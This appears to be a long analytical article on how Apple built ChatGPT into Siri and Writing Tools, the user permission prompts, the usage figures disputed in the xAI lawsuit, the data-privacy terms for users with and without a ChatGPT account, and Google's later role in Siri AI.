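# Craig Federighi on putting ChatGPT into Apple's software and on adding other companies' models

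## What Federighi announced in June 2024 and why Apple turned to an outside model

Craig Federighi, Apple's senior vice president of software engineering, is in charge of the operating systems that run the iPhone, iPad and Mac. On 10 June 2024, at the opening of Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), he announced that two parts of those systems would be able to pass requests to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT: Apple's voice assistant, Siri, and Writing Tools, a new feature that rewrites, proofreads and summarises text in almost any app. The announcement came near the end of about forty minutes on Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its own generative AI features, which it planned to release from that autumn with iOS 18, iPadOS 18 and macOS Sequoia.

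In 2024 Federighi and John Giannandrea, then Apple's senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy, both dealt with this subject. Giannandrea left at the end of 2025, and Federighi has since also run Apple's AI work. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, summarised a newsletter by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that portrayed Federighi as an AI sceptic worried about privacy, security and jobs. According to that summary, Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, has told him to move faster.

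Several people presented Apple Intelligence at the keynote. According to the speaker labels in Apple's official transcript, *Keynote (ASL)*, Federighi introduced the system, explained its architecture and delivered the whole ChatGPT passage, while a colleague, Kelsey Peterson, showed the new Siri. That afternoon, Justine Ezarik, the YouTuber known as iJustine, interviewed Federighi and Giannandrea in the Steve Jobs Theater. heise online's *Apple Intelligence*, an eyewitness report, noted that she asked nothing uncomfortable and that it remained unclear whether Apple had paid her or dictated the questions. The writer John Gruber asked harder questions the next evening in The Talk Show's *Live From WWDC 2024* (2024), a podcast recorded before a live audience. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, so an answer there may be from Federighi, Giannandrea or Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak.

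### Where a request can go

Apple prefers to handle requests on the device itself. iPhones with the A17 Pro chip, and iPads and Macs with M-series chips, run language and image models locally. They also keep what Federighi called a semantic index, a catalogue of the user's messages, mail, photos, calendar entries and files that software can search by meaning. For each request, the system looks up the relevant entries, which Apple calls personal context, and feeds them to the model. Federighi gave the example of asking whether he could still get to his daughter's play on time after a meeting had slipped to late afternoon. To answer, the software has to identify his daughter, find the details she sent days earlier and estimate the traffic between the office and the theatre.

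Apple built Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers with Apple's own chips, for requests that need a larger model than a phone can hold. The device sends these servers only the data relevant to the task. Federighi complained that outsiders cannot check a company's promises about ordinary cloud servers, because only the owner can see the software. The executives on The Talk Show explained Apple's remedy. Apple has to post each version of the server software to a public log, which it can add to but not rewrite. Before a device sends anything, a security chip in the server reports a fingerprint of the software the server has started. The device looks for that fingerprint in the log and does not connect if it is missing. Researchers can run the same software on a Mac and test whether it does what Apple says.

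A request that goes to ChatGPT leaves this arrangement. It runs on a model that Apple did not train, on another company's servers, which Apple's log does not cover. Its protections are different, and include a permission prompt and, as the executives said on The Talk Show, an obscured IP address (the number that identifies a user's internet connection) and a promise that nobody will log the request. The software chooses between the device and Private Cloud Compute based on the computing power a task needs, and the user doesn't have to notice. ChatGPT is instead used for a certain kind of question, and Federighi's reasons for adding it concern what kind that is.

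### The case he made for ChatGPT

Federighi began his part on Apple Intelligence by acknowledging that impressive chat tools already existed. They drew on knowledge of the world, he said, but "know very little about you or your needs", and Apple would supply that missing knowledge. He returned to the chat tools after he and his colleagues had presented the features that Apple's own models would run. Other systems, he said, were still useful for tasks that call for "broad world knowledge" or specialized expertise. Apple was building them into its own software so that people could use them "without having to jump between different tools". It would start with what he called the best of them, "the pioneer and market leader ChatGPT", which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

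Federighi gave three examples. Someone with fresh fish and garden vegetables wants ideas for an elaborate dinner, and Siri offers to put the question to ChatGPT. Someone else photographs a deck and asks which plants would suit it. A parent gets an illustrated bedtime story for a six-year-old who loves butterflies and riddles by using Compose, the part of Writing Tools that sends writing requests to ChatGPT.

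On The Talk Show, Gruber asked why Apple needed a partner, after the executives had confirmed that everything else they had discussed was Apple's own technology. They gave a fuller version of the same argument. They said people were excited about very large models and would use them anyway. Over the coming years they expected many such models, some specialised in law or health care, some free and some paid. Without a way to reach these models from within the system, users would be opening a chatbot and pasting text back and forth. The executives compared the built-in access to Safari, Apple's web browser, where people type a search into the address bar and another company's search engine answers it.

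That comparison is useful because it describes a commercial position as well as a convenience. A browser maker can rely on another company's search engine, but it has to decide which one comes first, and Federighi gave thin reasons for Apple's choice. *Craig Federighi says Apple hopes to add Google Gemini and other AI* (Miller, 2024) reports that at the iJustine talk he repeated that Apple wanted to "start with the best" and named Gemini as a model that might follow. He offered no comparison of models to show that ChatGPT was the best, which is a different claim from its being the market leader. Apple also did not disclose the price. Fortune (2024) listed the terms of the OpenAI deal among the things the keynote had left out, and when Gruber asked who was paying whom, he got jokes about the executives paying one another.

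### How well the division of labour holds

The split between personal context and world knowledge is about half right as a description of what Apple's models could and could not do. The dinner menu fits it, but the bedtime story fits poorly, because a butterfly story for a particular child requires little knowledge of the world and a good deal of knowledge about the child. Illustrations in many styles are not world knowledge either. The photograph of the deck, like the documents and PDFs that Federighi said users could also ask about, is the user's own material, yet here it goes to the outside model.

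A different distinction fits the examples better. Apple's models rework existing material, such as an email to shorten or a note to proofread, while ChatGPT creates new material. The executives came close to saying this on The Talk Show. One of them said Apple had no feature that would write a college essay about the world, and that the company had tried to limit language models to what they do well because they tend to produce false claims and keep asserting them. Federighi made the point more simply at the iJustine talk, saying that you don't take a teenager and tell him to fly the big plane, according to heise online.

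So the arrangement divided risk as well as work. Apple kept the tasks where a model works from a text or a calendar and is less likely to go wrong, and gave ChatGPT the open-ended ones, with a warning that it might make mistakes. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, emphasized this the day after the keynote, arguing that Apple had chosen a field that was valuable, open only to the maker of the phone, and safe for its reputation. In the keynote, Federighi did not give limiting risk as a reason for using ChatGPT, but it probably explains more of the design than the phrase about world knowledge does.

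Many people at the time took the blunter view that Apple was covering a gap in its own technology. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Stratechery said ChatGPT would do things "that Apple's AI can't handle". The technology writer Siegler, in *Apple's Artificial Approach to 'Apple Intelligence'*, described ChatGPT as an option for when Apple's AI was not up to a task, and wrote that investors had seemed unimpressed by the keynote until the OpenAI partnership came up. Elon Musk, who has a grudge against OpenAI, called it absurd that Apple could not make its own AI yet claimed it could guarantee what OpenAI would do with people's data.

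Stratechery drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argued that large models cost enormous sums to train and run and were becoming interchangeable, while Apple had the users. Apple could therefore offer a standard way to connect models to its software, let model makers compete for access, and leave them to bear the cost. The newsletter guessed that Apple was paying OpenAI nothing, and that Google and Anthropic were missing at the start because they had wanted money. If that guess is right, "start with the best" also meant starting with the company that accepted Apple's terms. But Apple had announced only one outside model in June 2024, which was weak evidence of a market in interchangeable models.

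Federighi's later remarks bear on both readings. In The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025), an interview with the columnist Joanna Stern, he said that Apple's newest server model was "GPT-4o class in many regards". Apple had gone to OpenAI for GPT-4o a year earlier. He would have had little reason to make the comparison if Apple had had such a model all along, so the gap seems to have been real. Yet Apple had not replaced ChatGPT with its better model. In the same interview, Federighi described new uses for ChatGPT, including generating images in Apple's Image Playground app and answering questions about whatever is on the screen. He said Apple would keep improving its own models and still wanted customers to have the best of everyone else's. A shortage explains why Apple needed an outside model in 2024, but not why it then gave ChatGPT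 more uses, which the supplier reading explains better.

### From "no chatbot" to a Siri app

The part of the plan that Apple had kept for itself ran late. At the 2024 keynote, Peterson had promised that Siri would be able to draw on personal context within the following year. In June 2025, Federighi told The Wall Street Journal that a first version had worked but was too unreliable when people strayed from the expected requests, and that Apple had moved to a second architecture. By then, users could send questions to ChatGPT through Siri, but Siri could not yet search their mail to tell them when their mother's flight landed, the sort of feature that was supposed to set Apple's product apart.

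In that round of interviews, Federighi insisted that none of this meant Apple should have built a chatbot. Apple's aim was to put AI inside the things people already do, "not a bolted-on chatbot on the side". He compared AI to the internet, saying that nobody had complained that Apple had no Amazon of its own, and that people could likewise use other companies' AI for some tasks without Apple having failed. A related remark, that Apple had decided to give people a chatbot "through ChatGPT" because it thought ChatGPT was the best, is often attributed to Federighi, including in the interview transcript, but AppleInsider attributes it to Joswiak.

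The Amazon comparison is weak in one respect: Apple never ran a general store, but it has offered a general assistant for years, and people expect to be able to ask it things. Stern raised this when she said that Siri ought to be as good as the competition or better, and Federighi agreed that "ultimately it should be". But an assistant that answers questions as well as ChatGPT is hard to tell apart from a chatbot. Federighi was more willing to leave other uses alone. When asked about people who turn to chatbots for life advice or as a stand-in therapist, he said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that this was reasonable but not the main thing Apple had set out to do.

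In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant for iOS 27, due that autumn. Axios headlined its article *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). Apple also announced a Siri app that opens from the home screen to past conversations, much like the ChatGPT app. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* called the app an apparent about-face.

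A journalist asked Federighi about the 2025 remarks at a question session at Apple Park, and 9to5Mac printed his full reply in *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all*. He said Siri was a conversational tool for use in the moment, and still not a separate place where people go to "chit-chat". It takes account of what is on the screen and works directly in the document a person is editing. But he said people would want to return to an earlier conversation, to continue it or look something up. Apple "did go back and forth" on how to let them, and concluded that an app is the natural way to find anything again on an iPhone. In another interview that month, with the journalist Laurie Segall, he also ruled out Siri as a romantic partner or a substitute for human company, according to iClarified.

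This explanation of the app is reasonable, but it covers only part of the change it was meant to explain. The 2024 objection to chat tools was that they knew nothing about the user and forced people to switch between programs. A Siri that starts from the screen and keeps a history in an app addresses both complaints, so the app alone doesn't contradict the earlier argument.

A demonstration at the same session weakened the first reason for using an outside model, which was world knowledge. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) describes how Mike Rockwell, the head of Siri engineering, asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri AI collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri used what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service to answer. Federighi had used nearly the same question, about a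 fish dinner, in 2024 to show why Siri needed ChatGPT. Two years later, Apple was answering it with its own service, part of a system that Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported Apple had built partly with Google's technology. The remaining reasons for offering outside models were their special expertise and some people's preference for another company's model.

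## How a request reaches ChatGPT and when the user is asked

Federighi's fish dinner example from the 2024 keynote also shows how the hand-off works, when a request leaves Apple's own models for an outside company's. The user asks Siri for menu ideas in the usual way. Siri determines that ChatGPT might be useful and asks permission to share the question. If the user agrees, the question goes to OpenAI and the answer appears in Siri, so the user never has to open ChatGPT.

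The photo of the deck takes the same path, except that Siri asks whether it may share the photo. Federighi didn't describe a prompt for documents or PDFs. The request for a bedtime story doesn't go through Siri. A parent opens Writing Tools in a text field, selects Compose, describes the story, and sends the description to ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page, *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, gives the same steps for the finished product. No software has to determine whether ChatGPT would help, because the parent has already chosen it. The help page also lists refining and rewriting text among ChatGPT's uses in Writing Tools, although in the keynote Apple's own models did the rewriting.

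According to Apple's transcript, Federighi then promised viewers that "you're in control over when ChatGPT is used" and that they "will be asked before any of your information is shared". Apple kept the first promise more fully than the second in the released product.

### What Apple released

Apple released the integration on 11 December 2024 in iOS 18.2, iPadOS 18.2 and macOS Sequoia 15.2 (Apple, 2024), just meeting the "later this year" timing given at the keynote. MacRumors noted in its guide that on the iPhone it required a 15 Pro or a 16 series model.

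Nothing goes to ChatGPT until the user turns on the ChatGPT extension. The extension is off by default, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a notice dated 12 December 2025. To turn it on, the user opens Settings, selects Apple Intelligence & Siri, then ChatGPT, then Set Up, continues past an introductory screen, and picks an option on a privacy screen, according to AT&T's tutorial *ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*. Siri can also suggest ChatGPT to people who have left it off. OpenAI's help page describes a separate switch, Setup Prompts, for those who don't want the suggestion.

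Once the extension is on, Siri sends a request directly to ChatGPT if the user names it, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem". Otherwise, Siri analyses whether ChatGPT might have useful results, and asks before sending anything. The user then taps a "Use ChatGPT" button and sees the message "Working with ChatGPT" until the answer arrives, according to iGeeksBlog's *How to Use ChatGPT on iPhone with Apple Intelligence*.

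Users can turn this question off with the Confirm ChatGPT Requests setting, which MacDailyNews' *How to use Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone* (2024) explained two days after the release. With the setting off, Siri still analyses each request but passes suitable ones to ChatGPT without asking.

The user has to confirm before Siri sends a photo or file to ChatGPT, and OpenAI says this applies even when the request begins with "Ask ChatGPT". One example in the MacDailyNews guide is asking ChatGPT to summarise an open document, such as a lease. Requiring confirmation here seems sensible, because a lease contains names, an address and a rent that the user may not have in mind, whereas a spoken question contains only what the user has just said.

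In visual intelligence, which identifies things through the iPhone's camera, the user points the phone at an object and taps Ask to send the picture to ChatGPT. According to Apple's notice, people choose separately whether to use ChatGPT in each feature that offers it.

Federighi's promise holds for photos and files, and for text as long as the user leaves the setting alone. Siri also doesn't ask when the user names ChatGPT in the request, but that user gives up little control. The setting is the main exception. In its notice, Apple repeats Federighi's promise almost word for word, then explains a few paragraphs later how to stop Siri from asking. The exception is small because the user has to choose it, but the choice lasts, so Siri may also send ChatGPT questions from a relative who borrows the iPad a year later and never agreed to this.

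### What the prompt achieves

The main benefit of the prompt is that people can see when their request is about to go to another company and can refuse. Requests sent to Private Cloud Compute also leave the phone, but no prompt appears before they are sent.

The prompt also depends on a decision the user doesn't see, because it appears only after Siri determines that ChatGPT might help. Apple's notice gives no more precise test. Siri can offer ChatGPT for a question that Apple's own software could have answered, in which case the user shares the question for little benefit. It can also keep a question that ChatGPT would have answered better, and because no prompt appears, the user has no reason to suspect a mistake. Users can avoid this by naming ChatGPT, but only if they already know it would do better. When the user has turned confirmation off, Siri alone determines whether a text question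 goes to ChatGPT.

People may also stop thinking about a question they see all the time, though the evidence for this is thin. iDrop News' *How to Stop Siri from Asking ‘Should I Use ChatGPT for That?’* calls it "very annoying to have Siri constantly ask permission", and iGeeksBlog expects regular ChatGPT users to feel the same. Both explain how to turn the prompt off, but they are guessing at their readers' irritation, and neither measured how people respond. Still, someone who has tapped "Use ChatGPT" forty times in a month probably doesn't consider the next request very carefully. If so, the separate rule for photos and files does more for privacy than the everyday prompt, since it presumably comes up less often and concerns more sensitive material.

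### How iOS 27 changed the choice

iOS 27 has two versions of the hand-off, depending on whether a person uses Siri AI, which OpenAI's help page still labels a beta. People who don't use it keep the earlier controls, with the setting renamed Confirm Requests. For people who do, ChatGPT sits in a list of extensions, and they can't turn confirmation off. OpenAI tells them to ask Siri explicitly for ChatGPT before sending a prompt, a photo or a file.

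It is less clear whether a Siri AI user who names ChatGPT must also confirm the request. The help page mentions skipping the prompt by saying "Ask ChatGPT" only for version 26, which suggests that both steps may be needed in Siri AI. Either way, Siri AI no longer seems to do what Federighi showed in 2024, when Siri itself identified a question that suited ChatGPT. A question about a fish dinner now stays with Apple's own service unless the user asks for ChatGPT.

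The new Siri app offers the same choice by touch. It starts with Siri, and the user can hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…", and pick Siri or ChatGPT from a small menu. Mendes (2026) described these steps in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* while iOS 27 was still in testing.

This is stricter than any earlier version of Apple's 2024 promise. It removes the lasting exception, and Siri can no longer guess wrong and offer ChatGPT to someone who doesn't want it. It is also less convenient. Federighi had wanted to spare people from jumping between tools, which included not having to know which tool suited which question. Siri AI users stay in one app, but they have to know when ChatGPT is worth asking for, and a menu behind a long press is easy to miss.

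### How much people used it

Most of the public evidence on use comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the integration harmed competition among chatbots. xAI suggested in its complaint that the deal might give OpenAI up to 55 percent of all chatbot prompts. OpenAI challenged the 55 percent figure when it asked the court to dismiss the case, which it did on 30 September according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025).

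Belanger (2025) reports in *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* that OpenAI thought xAI had arrived at its figure by dividing 1.5 billion Siri requests a day by 2.7 billion chatbot prompts a day, which gives about 55 percent. The 1.5 billion matches Kelsey Peterson's figure for all voice requests to Siri, given at the 2024 keynote. Peterson then asked Siri about the weather and had it set an alarm, and the calculation would count both requests as prompts to ChatGPT.

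OpenAI objected that the integration worked only on the latest iPhones, that owners had to opt in, and that the company could train only on requests from people who had linked a ChatGPT account. It argued that this left an "unknown, unpleaded fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of Siri's requests ("unpleaded" means that xAI's complaint had not stated it). The account requirement limits OpenAI's training data but not the use of ChatGPT, which also receives questions from people without an account. Apple's motion made the more relevant point that even people who have opted in don't send every Siri request to ChatGPT.

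These arguments make 55 percent look far too high, but they don't give a better estimate. The judge didn't give one either, letting the case go ahead that November without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

A year later OpenAI gave a fuller account. *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (Mendes, 2026) explains that the Financial Times first reported it from filings made public on 23 September 2026, in which OpenAI asked the court to rule before trial. OpenAI had expected a "halo effect" from Apple's brand and more paying subscribers, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026). A month after the launch, OpenAI cut its forecast of extra weekly users. TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*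 quotes OpenAI's filing, which described the integration as clearly "dramatically underperforming" by the time xAI sued.

The key figures in the filing are redacted, according to Homola's *Propadák jako alibi?* (2026), a Czech report whose title means "A flop as an alibi?", so outsiders can't judge how bad "dramatically" was. The title's question is fair, because OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that the deal had shut out competitors, and a feature that almost no one used could hardly have done that. OpenAI also argued that its market share was falling at the time, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report.

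OpenAI had also complained outside this case. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) noted that its unhappiness was already known before the filing documented it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Wants to Break Up With Apple Over Unfruitful Siri Integration* cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple because the partnership had brought in no new revenue stream. But a company that wants to renegotiate a deal benefits from calling it a failure, so these complaints are not independent support.

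The most persuasive detail is the lowered forecast. InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026) dates it to January 2025, seven months before xAI sued, when OpenAI had no antitrust case that would give it a reason to play down its numbers. But the forecast counted additional weekly users, so it presumably excluded people who already used ChatGPT and began to reach it through Siri as well. The integration could therefore have brought in fewer new customers than OpenAI hoped while existing customers used it a fair amount.

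OpenAI blamed low use partly on the steps that keep Federighi's promise, because ChatGPT was off by default and turning it on took several screens. Those steps probably reduced use, but it is hard to say by how much. According to the filing, as quoted in TechRadar's headline, Apple Intelligence itself "saw minimal usage". If so, many people never reached the ChatGPT setting. Slow responses may also have reduced use. When the analyst Gene Munster tested Siri in June 2025, adding ChatGPT improved the results but took 5 to 10 seconds on average, according to MacDailyNews' *Gene Munster’s grades* (2025). People who wanted ChatGPT could also open its app. Use through Siri may well fall further among people who have moved to Siri AI, because they now have to remember to ask for ChatGPT.

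## What happens to the data, with and without a ChatGPT account

After a user agrees to send a question to ChatGPT, its privacy depends on what OpenAI may do with it, and the rules differ for people who have connected a ChatGPT account. Federighi said at the keynote that ChatGPT would be free and would not require an account. According to Apple's transcript, he then promised that "your requests and information will not be logged". He added that ChatGPT subscribers would be able to connect their accounts and use the features they pay for.

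Federighi didn't say who would refrain from logging, or that the promise wouldn't apply to subscribers who connected their accounts. Both companies were clearer in writing that day. In its press release, Apple (2024) promised that OpenAI "won't store requests" and that users' IP addresses would be hidden, and added that ChatGPT's data policies would apply to anyone who connected an account. OpenAI (2024) announced the same terms. Federighi probably meant his sentence to cover only people without an account, since he had just mentioned them, but a subscriber watching the keynote could easily have missed that.

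When the feature came out in December 2024, Apple added that OpenAI would not train its models on requests from people without an account. It also said that hiding the IP address stops anyone from linking a person's sessions. Without a name or IP address, OpenAI should find it hard to tell that a question about a rash on Monday and one about divorce lawyers on Thursday came from the same phone.

### No account and a linked account

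The fuller terms are in Apple's privacy notice of 12 December 2025 and OpenAI's help article *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*. The table combines the two.

| | No account | Linked account |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI receives | The request and any attachments; time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use; general location | The same, connected to the user's ChatGPT account |
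| IP address | Hidden | Hidden |
| Storage | Forbidden, unless the law requires it | Allowed; conversations appear in the user's chat history |
| Training | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the user turns it off |
| Whose rules apply | The limits on OpenAI that Apple sets out in its notice | OpenAI's privacy policy and the user's ChatGPT settings |

Apple says that OpenAI uses the user's general location for purposes such as preventing fraud and complying with the law, and that without a linked account OpenAI receives nothing tied to the user's Apple Account. These limits protect users less when the request itself identifies them, as a lease or a CV would. Apple says OpenAI may process a request solely to fulfil it, while OpenAI says it does so to provide "a safe response" and comply with the law. The word "safe" suggests that OpenAI also screens requests for misuse, but neither company explains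 what happens to a request that fails such a check.

People who link an account get OpenAI's more powerful models. Their Siri conversations involving ChatGPT are also saved in that account, according to MacStories' hands-on review, *Apple Intelligence in iOS 18.2*. They can keep this history but opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI also offers Temporary Chat, which prevents both saving and training, but describes it as something people turn on in the ChatGPT app or website, so it may not cover questions asked through Siri. Business accounts fall under OpenAI's separate commitments to companies.

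According to Apple's notice, OpenAI receives only the requests that go to ChatGPT, so it doesn't learn about an alarm or a text message that Siri handles itself. Adorno (2026) overstates the sharing in *5 Essential Siri AI Privacy Settings You Need To Change*, warning that a linked account shares everything the user asks Siri with ChatGPT. Adorno also recommends turning the extension off, arguing that Siri AI has made it unnecessary.

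A person can also start under the stricter terms and end up under the looser ones. *Apple unintelligent for linking Siri to ChatGPT*, by the privacy campaigners at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objects that people who use up their free requests get a prompt to log in and upgrade. The criticism is fair, because the prompt reaches the heaviest users when they want an answer and are unlikely to be thinking about data policies. People can also continue a Siri conversation in the ChatGPT app or on its website, and from then on OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applies.

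Apple records how many requests go to ChatGPT and the approximate size of requests and answers. If the user has opted in to the Improve Siri and Dictation programme, Apple may also log the audio and transcript of the request, though it doesn't tie them to the user's Apple Account. For these users, Federighi's sentence isn't literally true even without a ChatGPT account, because Apple may keep a question that OpenAI has to discard.

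### How the terms have changed

9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s handling privacy with iOS 18.2’s ChatGPT integration* reprinted in full the earliest version of the notice, which came with a test release of iOS 18.2. That version barred OpenAI from storing requests or responses and made no exceptions. By 13 May 2025, Apple had added the words "unless required under applicable laws", so a court or a statute could oblige OpenAI to keep requests it would otherwise delete. The exception may have existed all along, since two companies can't agree to ignore a court order. But Federighi hadn't mentioned it, and Apple doesn't say in the notice whether users would find out if OpenAI had to rely on it.

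The December 2025 notice lists more of what OpenAI receives than earlier versions did. In those, Apple said that "only the request and attachments" would be sent, and mentioned the general location separately. It now adds the time zone, country, device type, language and feature in use, none of which is very revealing. Apple doesn't say whether OpenAI had just begun to receive these details or had received them from the start, in which case "only" was wrong.

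Apple also rearranged the notice so that the statement about hidden IP addresses covers everyone. It had appeared only under the heading for people without an account. Someone with a linked account gains little from a hidden IP address, because the account already connects their requests.

The test version allowed Apple to log ChatGPT's answers for people who had opted in to Improve Siri and Dictation. The notices since May 2025 mention only metadata about the answers, which is one change that favoured users.

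The main terms have otherwise stayed the same. MacRumors' *iOS 26 to Bring ChatGPT-5 Integration to Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported that they would carry over to iOS 26. According to the article, Apple hides IP addresses and "prevents OpenAI from storing user requests". "Prevents" is too strong, because Apple forbids OpenAI to store requests but has not described how it would stop OpenAI from doing so.

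### Why outsiders cannot check the promise

OpenAI can't record the user's IP address because it never receives it. But it needs the full text of a question to answer it, so Apple relies on OpenAI to delete the text afterward and not use it for training.

Federighi had complained about promises of this kind earlier in the same keynote, telling viewers that "you are unable to verify their claim". Apple's technical post *Private Cloud Compute* adds that when a cloud AI service promises not to log certain data, researchers generally can't verify the promise, and the service itself often can't reliably enforce it. The promise can be broken without bad faith. A new version of the software might accidentally log more than the old one, or a machine that distributes incoming traffic might record thousands of requests while staff are trying to fix a fault.

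All of this applies to OpenAI's servers. Neither company has described a way for outsiders to inspect the software that handles requests from Siri, so users have no known way to check what it does with their data. Federighi had warned about this problem minutes before he announced ChatGPT.

Private Cloud Compute reduces the need for trust by removing the tools that make such accidents possible. Its servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which lets staff log in to ordinary servers and run commands. They also create new random encryption keys for their storage every time they restart, which makes anything written earlier unreadable. If Apple added logging in a later version, it would have to list that version in the public log before any iPhone would send data to it, and researchers could then look for the change.

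The security firm Trail of Bits called the design of Private Cloud Compute exceptional in *PCC* (2024), but pointed out that the servers still need access to unencrypted data. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, can't yet handle models of this size. Users therefore still have to trust Apple's chips and engineering, though researchers can test much of that engineering themselves.

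A contract gives a different kind of protection. If OpenAI broke the terms, Apple could presumably sue or end the arrangement, and OpenAI's reputation would suffer. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI takes the training rule seriously. Belanger reports that xAI alleged in its lawsuit that the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to billions of prompts as training data. OpenAI answered in court, where a false statement would be riskier than in a press release, that it could train only on requests from linked accounts.

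But a contract can't prevent accidents, and it can be enforced only if somebody discovers a breach. Apple's notice mentions no audits or penalties. The threat of ending the deal is probably also weaker now that OpenAI describes the integration as a commercial disappointment. A contract also can't override the law. A court could in principle order Apple to change Private Cloud Compute too, but the new software would still have to appear in the public log.

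Stronger protection might be possible even though OpenAI is a separate company. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that in 2026 the company began running some of its own AI workloads on Google's servers under the same privacy requirements. But Apple keeps complete control of the software there and publishes it for inspection. OpenAI would have to accept similar control and inspection of the software that runs ChatGPT, and AI companies often treat such software as a trade secret.

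### Musk's security objection

On the day Apple announced the arrangement, Elon Musk wrote in a post reprinted by Tech.co that he would ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple integrated OpenAI "at the OS level", which he called "an unacceptable security violation". Visitors would have to leave their Apple devices at the door.

Musk didn't spell out his reasoning, but there is a serious case for it. An employer can ban an app and check whether it is on a work phone. But an operating system is on every phone of that make, and it has access to the mail, files and screen contents that the employer wants to protect. If it has a built-in route to an outside AI company, an employee can approve sending out a confidential document in a few taps, and the employer suffers the loss. In Musk's case, the outside company also competes with xAI, and he has no way to check what it keeps.

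Under the documented design, OpenAI's software can't read the phone. If it could, Musk would have been right to call the integration a security violation. Once the user has turned the extension on, OpenAI receives the question and any photo or file the user has agreed to send, but it has no access to the index of mail and messages that Apple's own models use. In the test version of iOS 27, 9to5Mac found that ChatGPT couldn't see what the user had said to Siri earlier in the same conversation.

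An employee could also send a document to ChatGPT through a browser, where OpenAI's ordinary policies apply. Sending it through Apple's software without a ChatGPT account is safer, as long as OpenAI keeps its word.

Employers can limit the risk on the devices they manage. In Apple Developer Forums' *Apple Intelligence Management*, someone asked whether an organisation could allow on-device AI while blocking both Apple's servers and outside providers such as ChatGPT. An Apple product manager replied that no such control exists, but that organisations can manage or turn off individual features. 9to5Mac found that the test version of the Siri app still listed ChatGPT as an option when the ChatGPT extension was off, though its report doesn't establish whether a request would have gone through.

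Musk's objection is therefore weak as a claim about OpenAI's access to the phone, but it has some merit as a claim about trust. Once an employee has sent a document, the employer has to rely on OpenAI to delete it. If the employee has linked a personal account, OpenAI may keep the document and train on it, so a company with valuable secrets could reasonably turn the feature off. The rule for visitors is harder to defend, because a visitor with an Android phone and the ChatGPT app could send OpenAI the same photograph.

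## The promise of other models and what came of it

Musk also had a commercial reason to dislike the arrangement, because Siri offered OpenAI's chatbot and not xAI's Grok. On the day of the announcement, Federighi had suggested that ChatGPT would not always be the only choice. Apple said in the keynote that it planned to add more models but named none. Federighi named one that afternoon in the talk with iJustine.

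### What he said about Gemini

Reporters at the talk quoted the remark in slightly different words. Miller, in *Craig Federighi says Apple hopes to add Google Gemini*, gave the longest version. Federighi said that people might come to prefer certain models for tasks such as creative writing or coding, and that Apple wanted users "ultimately to bring a model of their choice". He said Apple might therefore integrate models "like Google Gemini in the future". He finished with "nothing to announce right now, but that's our direction".

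Engadget's *Apple may integrate Google's Gemini AI into iOS in the future* (2024) describes how users "choose the models they want, maybe Google Gemini in the future", but omits the word "direction". TechRadar's *Good news, Scarlett Johansson, you may not have to use ChatGPT* (2024) describes how they "bring the model of their choice", and includes both the direction and the disclaimer.

The three versions are probably different journalists' notes of the same sentence, so the difference between "bring" and "choose" is weak evidence of what Federighi meant. It could matter because users who bring a model decide which ones are acceptable, while users who choose one may be picking from a list Apple drew up. All three versions include "ultimately" and mention Gemini only as a possibility.

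Miller's headline tied the remark to iOS 18, but Federighi doesn't do so in any of the quoted versions. He described a direction without making a commitment. He gave no date, software version or signed partner, so Apple had no deadline to miss. It is still fair to ask how far Apple has moved in that direction.

If people want different models for different kinds of work, as Federighi suggested, one outside model won't satisfy them, even a very good one. In the keynote, he had justified adding ChatGPT by its knowledge of the world, which a single good model can supply.

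### Google's part in Siri AI

Since then, people have meant three different things when they talk about Apple opening up to other models. Federighi described the first, in which Siri could offer Gemini as it offers ChatGPT. In the second, Apple could use Google's technology to build its own models. In the third, Apple could create a framework that lets many companies connect their chatbots to Siri.

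Apple once worked on a deal for Siri to pass questions to Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), but the company has not released such a feature. Google's technology went into Siri AI instead.

Federighi explained Google's role to journalists on 8 June 2026, a few hours after that year's keynote (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). He said Apple doesn't use the Gemini app or any of its code on the iPhone. It uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" and doesn't use the infrastructure through which Google delivers those models. Siri AI doesn't rely on Google Search for its knowledge either.

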